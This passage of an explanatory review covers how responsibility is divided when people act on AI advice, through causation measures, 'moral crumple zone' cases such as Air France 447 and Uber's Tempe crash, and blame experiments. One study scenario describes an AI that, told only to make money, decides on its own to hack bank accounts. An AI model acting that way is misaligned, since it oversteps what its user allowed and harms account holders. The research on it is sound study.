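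In civil cases, the injured person generally has to show that something more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the cause to more than double the risk, which makes the formula's result greater than 50%. A silent AI would pass this test when compared with a correct AI, because it multiplies the risk of a miss by 8, but would fail when compared with no AI, because it multiplies the risk by only 1.33. Failing doesn't prove that the AI probably made no difference, because the formula's result may be only a minimum.

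### Choosing the baseline

Statistics can supply p0 for any comparison, but they can't determine which comparison is fair. Each one fits a different complaint:

- A patient who objects that the hospital's purchase of the AI made care worse should compare it with no AI, which gives 25%.
- A patient who objects to this particular mistake should compare it with a correct flag, which gives 87.5%.
- A patient who objects that the product was worse than its competitors should compare it with a typical rival. If a rival would have flagged nine in ten of these bleeds, the radiologist would have missed 8.5% of them, which gives about 79%.

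The developer can reply that nobody promised a perfect AI, and the hospital can reply that patients are better off overall. If the AI flags 900 of every 1,000 bleeds, the radiologist misses 45 of those and 40 of the other 100. That makes 85 missed bleeds, compared with 300 if the radiologist worked alone. But the radiologist would have caught about 10 of those 85 without the AI. Whether those patients have a complaint depends on whether a hospital may impose a new risk on some patients to remove a larger one from others, and measuring causation can't answer that.

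In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) measure blame against an explicit reference action. They consider systems that decide by themselves when confident and otherwise ask a human. They call a mistake inevitable if the human working alone would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. They hold the AI and whoever designed its mechanism for asking responsible for avoidable mistakes. They also hold these two responsible for an inevitable mistake if the AI never asked, because they think it should have. Asking would not have changed the outcome in that case, so their judgment rests on a standard for how an AI should behave rather than on causation.

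### How much of a decision is the human's

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a human's contribution over many decisions rather than one. Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If Y is the system's output and Z is the action taken, the human's share is

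Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's output is known. If the human always follows the system, nothing remains and the share is 0. If the human's choices have no connection with the system's output, the share is 1. For example, suppose a system flags half of all cases. A human who follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it points, has a share of about 47%, and one who follows it 99% of the time has a share of about 8%.

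Douer and Meyer calculated the human's causal share of an outcome, assuming the human uses the system as well as possible. The share falls as the system improves relative to the human. When the system is more than twice as good at telling real signals from noise, the human's share drops below 20%, even if the human makes every final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has much influence. They also found that the share can be the same whether a human must approve each action or can only cancel it, though their model ignores time pressure. So a doctor's causal share could be identical at Levels I and II of the American Medical Association's scale.

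This measure has an important weakness for assigning blame. A radiologist who always agrees with the AI has a share of 0, whether they study every scan or never look at one. A radiologist who always reported the opposite of what the AI indicated would also get 0, because the AI's output would predict every report perfectly.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) assesses a single past event by the human's share of the information behind the decision and by how reasonable the decision was. In one example, a system that is somewhat better than the human reports a signal, while the human sees strong evidence of noise. The system's report alone would make a signal 72% likely, and the human's evidence alone would make it 1% likely. Together, they make it about 8% likely, so the human overrides the system and turns out to be wrong. The human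 supplied 79% of the information but made an entirely reasonable choice, which would go wrong about 8% of the time. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag could likewise have a large causal share and no blame.

### What users and observers think

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested whether people's impressions match the measure. They paired up 60 engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, played a quality inspector and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. The penalty for missing a defect was twice the penalty for discarding a good item. Each actor worked through 100 items with each of two alert systems, one about as good as the actor and the other much better.

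| | System as good as the actor | Much better system |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's share with ideal use of the system | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's share as measured | 81% | 49% |
| Responsibility as actors rated it (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Responsibility as observers rated it (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors relied more on the better system, but far less than they should have. Douer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had tested the same two systems without observers, and those actors behaved almost identically. Actors and observers recognized that the actor mattered less with the better system, but observers saw a smaller difference. Actors also rated the weaker system as worse than themselves, though it was as good as they were.

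Douer and Meyer take this as a sign that observers don't give enough weight to what a system contributes, but their data leave some doubt about that. Roughly converting the ratings so that 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, actors put their own share with the better system at 25%, and observers put it at 35%. The measured share was 49%, so the observers were closer. Their estimate was too high only in comparison with an ideal user's share, and the actors they watched weren't ideal users.

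The experiment also differed from hospital work in that the participants were students, they learned after each item whether they had been right, and nobody was harmed. Defects made up 40% of the items, whereas Douer and Meyer expect people to rely more on an alert system when what it detects is rare. The observers watched every decision, which a manager or a juror doesn't. In a separate study of a factory control room, Douer, Meyer and a colleague found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified.

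## Moral crumple zones, where blame exceeds control

The managers in Douer and Meyer's control-room study held operators responsible for more than the operators had contributed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes an extreme version of this pattern. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take most of the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did. She named the pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense.

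Elish wrote about how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in America. She did not write about legal liability, though she expects public perceptions to influence accident reports and the law. Most of her cases involve machines that act by themselves and hand control to a person when something goes wrong. Someone who receives advice has more formal control than that person, but may have little real control if they don't have time to check the advice or can't tell that it's wrong.

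### Scapegoats, crumple zones and deserved blame

A scapegoat is someone whom others choose to blame, usually to protect themselves. For example, a hospital director makes a radiologist a scapegoat by telling reporters that the radiologist was careless, when the director knows that a software fault hid a warning. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, because the design of the system and the rules around it steer blame toward the operator.

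Elish shows how this works with autopilots. US regulations have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot hands over on time and the plane then crashes, the autopilot has met its standard. Under these rules only the pilot can have failed, so the pilot can get the blame without anyone lying. A label that warns against using a brain-bleed detector to rule out a bleed can steer blame toward a radiologist in the same way.

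Sometimes the operator deserves the blame. A radiologist who signs off a scan without opening it is not a crumple zone, even if the software performed badly. Comparing how much control a person had with how much blame they received helps tell the cases apart.

Control depends on whether the person had the information to see that something was wrong, and the time, skill and authority to respond. A useful check is the substitution test, which the safety researcher James Reason popularized. It involves considering whether another competent person with the same training and information would have done the same thing.

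Blame, which includes headlines, official findings, criminal charges and lost jobs, can be unfair in two ways. A person may get more blame than their conduct deserves, or they may get the right amount while a company with more control gets none. The second doesn't make the person less guilty, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided. People who call someone a moral crumple zone could mean either, but only the first means that the person was blamed too much.

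### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve jammed open, so cooling water drained out. The backup pipes were useless because staff had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed.

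No instrument showed the operators the level of the cooling water directly. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Of Elish's cases, this is the closest to advice, because the operators decided what to do based on instrument readings, which were wrong. They had the authority to act and hours to do it, but they lacked the information. Another competent crew looking at the same panel might well have shut off the pumps too. The managers had known for weeks that the filters in the pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

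The operators still got most of the blame. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. President Carter's commission described systemic problems at the plant but concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened.

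Even if the journalist was right, the operators' action was only one but-for cause, and the jammed valve was another. Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error, though humans also designed the control room and decided to keep running a plant with clogged filters. By the test above, this is a clear moral crumple zone, because the operators made a real mistake but had no control over the information that would have prevented it.

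### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped blocking pilot inputs that would stall the plane.

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. One of the two junior pilots at the controls raised it. The other tried to take over, but pilots in an Airbus can't feel each other's control inputs, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The angle, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 41, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the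 reading became valid again and the stall warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

Elish accepts that the pilots should initially have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Their control got worse as the warnings became misleading. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and skills fade when people rarely use them. American news reports focused on the crew's confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

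French courts took much longer and reached a different conclusion. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court revived it in 2021. A trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. It called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

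Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults. The court held that Airbus:

- should have displayed a message in the first seconds explaining where the failure came from;
- had not introduced a stall recovery procedure that would have let the crew respond properly, even though experts thought the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet;
- had rated the failure of the sensors as "major" when it should have been "dangerous", which kept European regulators from ordering corrective action and kept the planes flying;
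- had been slow to tell airlines what it knew.

Air France had not trained its pilots for this situation and had not learned from similar incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. Almost every item on the list concerns something the pilots needed but didn't have, such as information, a procedure or practice. The court in effect explained why the crew had less control than the early coverage assumed.

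The phrase "solely and entirely responsible" goes further than the list of faults. The court says that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to a situation that made the deaths possible. It also rejects the defense's argument that the pilots' faults alone caused the crash, which is compatible with the pilots having made serious mistakes. The two French rulings mainly disagree about whether better training and information would certainly have changed what the pilots did. The same difficulty arises when a radiologist never saw a flag.

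The court also never had to weigh the companies' responsibility against the crew's, because all three pilots died and a French court can't try the dead. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), which is less than €1,000 for each person killed. The French airline pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which had not ruled as of early December 2026. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicts the public prosecutors' submissions and the 2023 acquittal.

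### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and to rely on the operator instead. Vasquez was looking down toward her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

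Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she could have watched the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, Bus & Motorcoach News reported. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program while the television show she was accused of watching played on another phone, but in either case she wasn't looking at the road.

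Uber had even more control. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. According to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, the system wasn't designed to alert the operator either. Its software made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, and Uber later told investigators that a revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. People who monitor a machine that almost never requires intervention are known to become complacent, and Uber had put Vasquez in the car alone.

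In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber's choices had made such a crash inevitable.

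Both lawyers had a point. Probation doesn't seem too harsh for someone who spent the trip looking at a phone while a test car drove itself through a city at night. So Vasquez probably wasn't a crumple zone in the sense of getting more blame than she deserved. But Uber faced no charge, even though it had designed the car to depend on her attention and done little to keep her attentive. It settled with Herzberg's family, and Wamsley quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warning that the prosecutor's decision "doesn't exonerate Uber".

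### The strike on a school in Minab

The pilots and Vasquez either took over from machines or should have. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a system advised the people who approved targets, though outsiders know much less about this case. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

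Press reports citing US officials give three explanations for the strike: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

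The officials' explanations would put the blame on different people. If the intelligence was out of date, the fault may lie with whoever maintained the records, and the person who approved the target may have seen nothing wrong. If someone ignored a warning, that person had the information and failed to use it. If people relied too much on AI, the fault could lie with the person who approved the target or with commanders who demanded a pace that left no time for checking.

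Even if Amodei's statement is correct, it doesn't settle any of this, because a person can make the final decision after an hour's study or after a few seconds. A thousand targets in 24 hours works out at one every 86 seconds, but many people presumably worked in parallel, so the average can't be used to tell how long anyone spent on the school. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside can say how much control the person who approved the strike had. No named individual has yet taken the blame. The risk of a crumple zone is that people will accept "a human decided" as an explanation before anyone has found out what that human could have known.

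### Whether doctors can catch wrong advice

Researchers can measure people's control over advice more directly by giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, would reduce a doctor's real control without changing their formal control.

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and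 the second scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The average understates the effect of the errors, because half of the advice in the second group was fine. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, doctors scored about 62% on those cases. So the errors lowered scores considerably, but the doctors didn't always copy them.

It's less clear how much of the gap is automation bias. As with the silent bleed detector, the answer depends on the baseline, and this trial had no group without AI advice. Correct advice may have helped the first group, in which case part of the gap is just the second group's lack of that help.

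Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a better chance to discover an AI's mistake. In two experiments, an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients one at a time and learned how each fared, so they could have worked out that the classification was wrong. The treatment was moderately effective for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work for anyone in the second. The physicians generally trusted the classification in both experiments, and in the second they didn't notice that the treatment was useless.

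The substitution test counts against blaming these physicians, even though they had the information, because other physicians with the same evidence made the same mistake. A hospital could review the results for hundreds of patients together, so it is much better placed to notice that a classification made no difference. If it never reviews them, it has failed to use control that no individual doctor has.

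A larger study suggests that experienced doctors can resist bad advice in some conditions. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues showed images of skin conditions with an AI's diagnosis to nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, its diagnosis alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and adding an explanation in fluent prose lowered it by 21.1%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

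Physicians were more likely to defer to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. The Pakistani doctors could consult ChatGPT whenever they chose, which may be one reason they did worse. But they were also diagnosing from written cases rather than judging images.

A radiologist usually can't choose when the software shows its result. The hospital or the developer decides that, and showing the result before the radiologist reads the scan reduces the radiologist's ability to catch its mistakes. If the radiologist then follows a wrong result, the timing is part of the explanation. This doesn't excuse a radiologist who never looks at the scan, but two radiologists who make the same mistake with equal care may have had different amounts of control.

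### Choosing from a list of one

A system can also reduce a person's control by limiting their options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a broken camera. In each one, the video stopped, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

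People with a single option made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct action available. They rejected that option in only 22 of about 700 decisions. People who could choose between two actions did no better than those who could choose among six.

In the final emergency, the drone crashed no matter what the participants did, and they then rated their responsibility. Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. But participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants didn't rate the developer as more responsible when they rated themselves as less responsible.

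People without a real choice felt less responsible for the result, which is on the whole a sensible reaction. But if two options are enough to make someone feel responsible, a designer could abuse the effect by adding a second option that nobody would sensibly choose, and the operator would still feel that the decision was theirs. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, and argue that it would be unreasonable to hold a person morally responsible for choosing between one suitable action and one unsuitable one. A hospital system that offers "accept" and "override with written justification" to a doctor with no time to write is similar.

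The experiment is limited as evidence about blame because the participants weren't professionals, no real drone crashed, and the participants rated their own responsibility, which isn't the same as what an employer or a court would assign to them. After a real accident, others may hold operators responsible even if the operators feel that they had no choice.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that the usual arrangement, in which the AI recommends and the clinician accepts or rejects, reduces the clinician's role to a sense check on the machine while leaving the clinician legally accountable for the decision. The clinician then absorbs liability for recommendations without enough understanding of how the system reached them or enough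 practical control over them. They add that this could make things worse for clinicians already distressed at having harmed a patient, and could leave less room for discussing treatment with patients.

The complaint that clinicians lack understanding is weak if they know the system's track record, but the complaint that they lack practical control is harder to answer. A clinician who forms a view first, has time to compare it with the AI's and can override the AI without penalty has a good deal of control, and should expect blame for following an obvious error. A clinician who sees the recommendation first, has 30 seconds per case and must justify every disagreement has very little control, but the law may hold both clinicians to the same standard.

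The argument is a warning about what the usual arrangement makes likely, and doesn't show how often clinicians have been held liable for an AI's mistakes. A liability sink also differs from Elish's crumple zone in that the legal burden can fall on a clinician even if the press, the patient and the public all blame the software or never hear about the case.

### When blame goes elsewhere

Elish herself describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed commands quickly in a certain sequence, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, so the technician delivered more. Patients sued the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a computer mistake. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost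 two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.

This suggests that crumple zones form when an accident is sudden and public and the operator visibly did something. Medical errors often come to light slowly and in private, which might protect doctors from the kind of coverage the pilots received. It wouldn't protect them from a complaint or lawsuit, where the doctor's name is on the report and the software's role may not be obvious.

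Joseph Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested Elish's idea on people eligible for jury service, which helps address the possible objection that she picked accidents that suited her argument. Participants read about a crash involving a semi-autonomous car or a bail decision that relied on a racially biased algorithm. They placed most of the fault on the human who took over from the machine, even when that person had almost no chance of doing well. When one human handed over to another, participants split the fault equally between them. Explaining why such handovers go wrong may have partly corrected the bias, though Avery considers this evidence preliminary.

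Operators do make errors, and organizations have good reasons to put one identifiable person in charge. Someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to take care. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, and notes that automation has made flying much safer. The problem arises when people are given a job they can't do reliably. Decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of monitoring, and Google's self-driving project gave up on designs that required drivers to do this. Porter and colleagues argue that a duty should be achievable. An employer who assigns an unachievable one shares the blame when the person fails.

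Courts can also blame companies. Four months after the Air France ruling, a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the maximum for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel, as allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly at fault for a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot system. But courts usually act long after the press has assigned blame. The *Los Angeles Times* took two weeks to blame the operators at Three Mile Island, while a court convicted the companies 17 years after the Air France crash.

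The AI can also become the crumple zone. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) studied people who messaged each other with the help of AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. The suggested replies were advice in the strict sense, since the other person chose whether to send them. But the stakes were low, and neither person was a professional with a duty to get the message right. A patient may be less willing to excuse a doctor who follows an AI's suggestion than a friend who sends an AI-suggested reply.

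## How onlookers divide blame between a human and an AI

An AI advisor could lead onlookers to blame the decision maker either less or more. Bad advice is a partial excuse, because the decision maker wasn't the only one to get the answer wrong. But many people think it makes no sense to blame a machine, so they may put all the blame on the person. Hohenstein and Jung's experiment on AI-suggested messages found the first effect, and Avery's experiment on failed handovers found something like the second.

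In the experiments so far, onlookers blame people who follow an AI's bad advice less than people who did the same thing with no advice, but at least as much as people who had a human helping them, and sometimes noticeably more.

### Biased decisions with and without an advisor

In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (2022), researchers at MIT asked participants to judge decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and health care whose results suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. The reduction was about as large when a human advisor had contributed instead.

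The participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. That should have made the AI a poor excuse, since relying on a source is normally easier to excuse when there is good reason to trust it. Perhaps the participants weren't judging whether the reliance was reasonable. A racially biased decision raises the suspicion that the person who made it is prejudiced, and an AI that picked up bias from its data offers a more innocent explanation. If that explains the result, an AI might reduce the blame less for a radiologist who misses a bleed, since nobody suspects the radiologist of ill will. MIT's summary of the study gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

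### An AI in place of a colleague

Nyilasy and colleagues compared how people divide responsibility with an AI and with a human teammate. In their first study, 302 people imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an internal audit then found their team responsible for discriminatory lending. Participants rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (all). Three more studies varied the mistake and asked some people to judge another employee instead of themselves.

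| Whom participants judged | The team's mistake | Human's share with a human teammate | Human's share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | 41 | 48 |
| Another employee (602 people across this row and the next) | Falsified client finances | 51 | 65 |
| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 |
| Themselves (296 people) | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 48 | 59 |
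| Another employee (601 people across this row and the next) | Discriminatory lending | 55 | 64 |
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 45 | 56 |

The AI raised the human's share by 7 points in the first study and by 9 to 13 points in the others. (The paper's table gives the largest gap as 14 points, but the averages in its text give 13.) These effects range from small to fairly large, at 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. They did not differ significantly with the seriousness of the mistake. The shift in responsibility was about as large for a filing error that caused another team some overtime as for falsified finances.

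People disagreed a good deal about how to divide responsibility, which the averages don't show. In the 602-person study, most people who read about two human employees put the slider near the middle, a sensible answer because the story didn't indicate which of them had made the mistake. When one of the two was an AI, the answers varied much more. Some people must have put nearly all the responsibility on the human, while others split it evenly or put more on the AI. People also blamed themselves less than they blamed other employees, by 8 to 10 points in the last study, which is about as large as the effect of the AI.

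Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as less free to decide for itself, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned the result. In the 602-person study, participants gave the human a larger share of the team's autonomy when the teammate was an AI. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by 12 points on average, and the autonomy ratings accounted for about 5 of them. The researchers also tested whether the AI threatened people's self-worth and whether people thought it lacked a mind, but neither explained the effect.

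The evidence about autonomy is weaker than it looks, though. Participants rated responsibility first and autonomy afterwards, on similar sliders, so assigning responsibility to the human may have led them to rate the human as more autonomous. The researchers didn't preregister their predictions and analyses, but they did find the same pattern four times.

The AI in these stories was also a teammate rather than an advisor, and the stories don't establish who had the final say. Readers will probably assume that a person working with an AI has it, while either of two human colleagues might. Part of the extra responsibility may therefore come from a reasonable guess about how the bank worked.

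### What people will pay to punish

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked people to spend money on punishment, because ratings cost nothing to give. Sixty people first chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Before choosing, some of them read advice recommending one of the options, written by either a person or GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the possible choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took 3 from the person who had chosen. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and carried out some of the punishments with real money.

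The judges spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing someone who had chosen selfishly without advice, and 4.3 points, about a fifth less, on someone who had followed advice to be selfish. They punished people about equally whether a human or GPT-4 had written the advice, and the data are consistent with a difference of at most about a third of a point.

Advice could also increase the punishment of the person who received it. The judges spent about 6.1 points punishing people who chose selfishly after advice to be generous, again regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote the advice. They spent 2.2 points punishing people who chose generously against a human's selfish advice, compared with 1.9 for people who chose generously with no advice. The difference is small, but it suggests that people can be punished for overriding bad advice even when they are right to do so.

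The judges also divided responsibility between the advisor and the person who chose. When someone had followed selfish advice, a human advisor received 38% of the responsibility and an AI advisor 36%, with the rest going to the person who chose. This analysis was exploratory. The difference is in the same direction as the one Nyilasy and colleagues found but much smaller, perhaps partly because everyone knew who had decided.

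Leib and colleagues offer several possible reasons why people who were held slightly more responsible when advised by an AI weren't punished more. The judges may not have been willing to pay to punish such a small difference, or they may have given the advisor less thought because they could punish only the person who chose. Leib and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that a 2-point gap in responsibility is too small to show up in punishment, and their data support it. When people rejected a human's generous advice, the judges gave the advisor about 22 fewer points of responsibility than when people followed selfish advice, and spent about 1.9 more points on punishment. At that rate, a 2-point gap in responsibility would change punishment by less than a fifth of a point, which the experiment was far too small to detect, so the two results may not conflict.

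The experiment had real consequences, but the stakes were a few pounds. The judges also knew only what the advice recommended, because they never read it. If they had read a persuasive argument for the wrong choice, they might have had more sympathy for the person who followed it.

### When the AI gives the instructions

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants from the UK and the US read about a theft from hacked bank accounts. In one study a human gave instructions to an AI, and in another an AI gave the same instructions to a human. Each study had about 160 participants, who rated the blame of the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so a high rating for one didn't force a low rating for the other.

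| Who instructs whom | The instruction | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs AI | Make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human instructs AI | Make money (the AI decides to hack) | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs human | Make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI instructs human | Make money (the human decides to hack) | 94 | 25 |

The lower two rows are the closest to advice, because the AI makes a suggestion and a human acts on it. When the AI had suggested the whole crime, the human who committed it got 87, the same as a human who had ordered an AI to commit it. A human who thought of the hacking without help got 94, so the AI's suggestion lowered the score by only about 7 points. An AI that hacked accounts on a human's orders got 47. People seem to accept obedience as an excuse much more readily for a machine than for a person, who could have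 refused.

That is a fair criticism of a bank robber, but it may not apply to a radiologist. Anyone can see that hacking accounts is wrong, but a radiologist may have no way of telling that an AI's "no bleed" is mistaken. Carro and Lagnado also didn't include a version in which one human instructs another, so their results can't show whether an AI's suggestion excuses people less than a human's would.

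Carro and Lagnado also found that blame on the human depends on who else is in the story. When they added a company that had built the AI and skipped its security tests, participants lowered their ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. In another study, they described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had asked only for money in both versions.

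### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI was compared with | Measure | Effect of the AI on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* | No advisor | Responsibility | Lower |
| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* | Human advisor | Responsibility | About the same |
| Leib and colleagues | No advice | Punishment | About a fifth lower if the human followed selfish advice |
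| Leib and colleagues | Human advisor | Punishment | None |
| Leib and colleagues | Human advisor | Share of responsibility | 2 points higher if the human followed selfish advice |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human teammate | Share of responsibility | 7 to 13 points higher |

Findings that AI advice raises or lowers blame seem to conflict mostly because they rest on different comparisons. An AI advisor can reduce the decision maker's blame compared with having no advisor, but reduce it less than a human advisor would. The main exception to this reduction is a decision maker who rejects good advice. Judges in Leib and colleagues' study punished these people more than people who had received no advice, so someone who overrides an AI that turns out to be right can end up worse off than if they had had no AI.

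How researchers measure blame also affects the results. If participants have to divide 100 points between a person and a colleague, replacing the colleague with something they consider blameless automatically raises the person's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 199 American participants who divided the fault for harms involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

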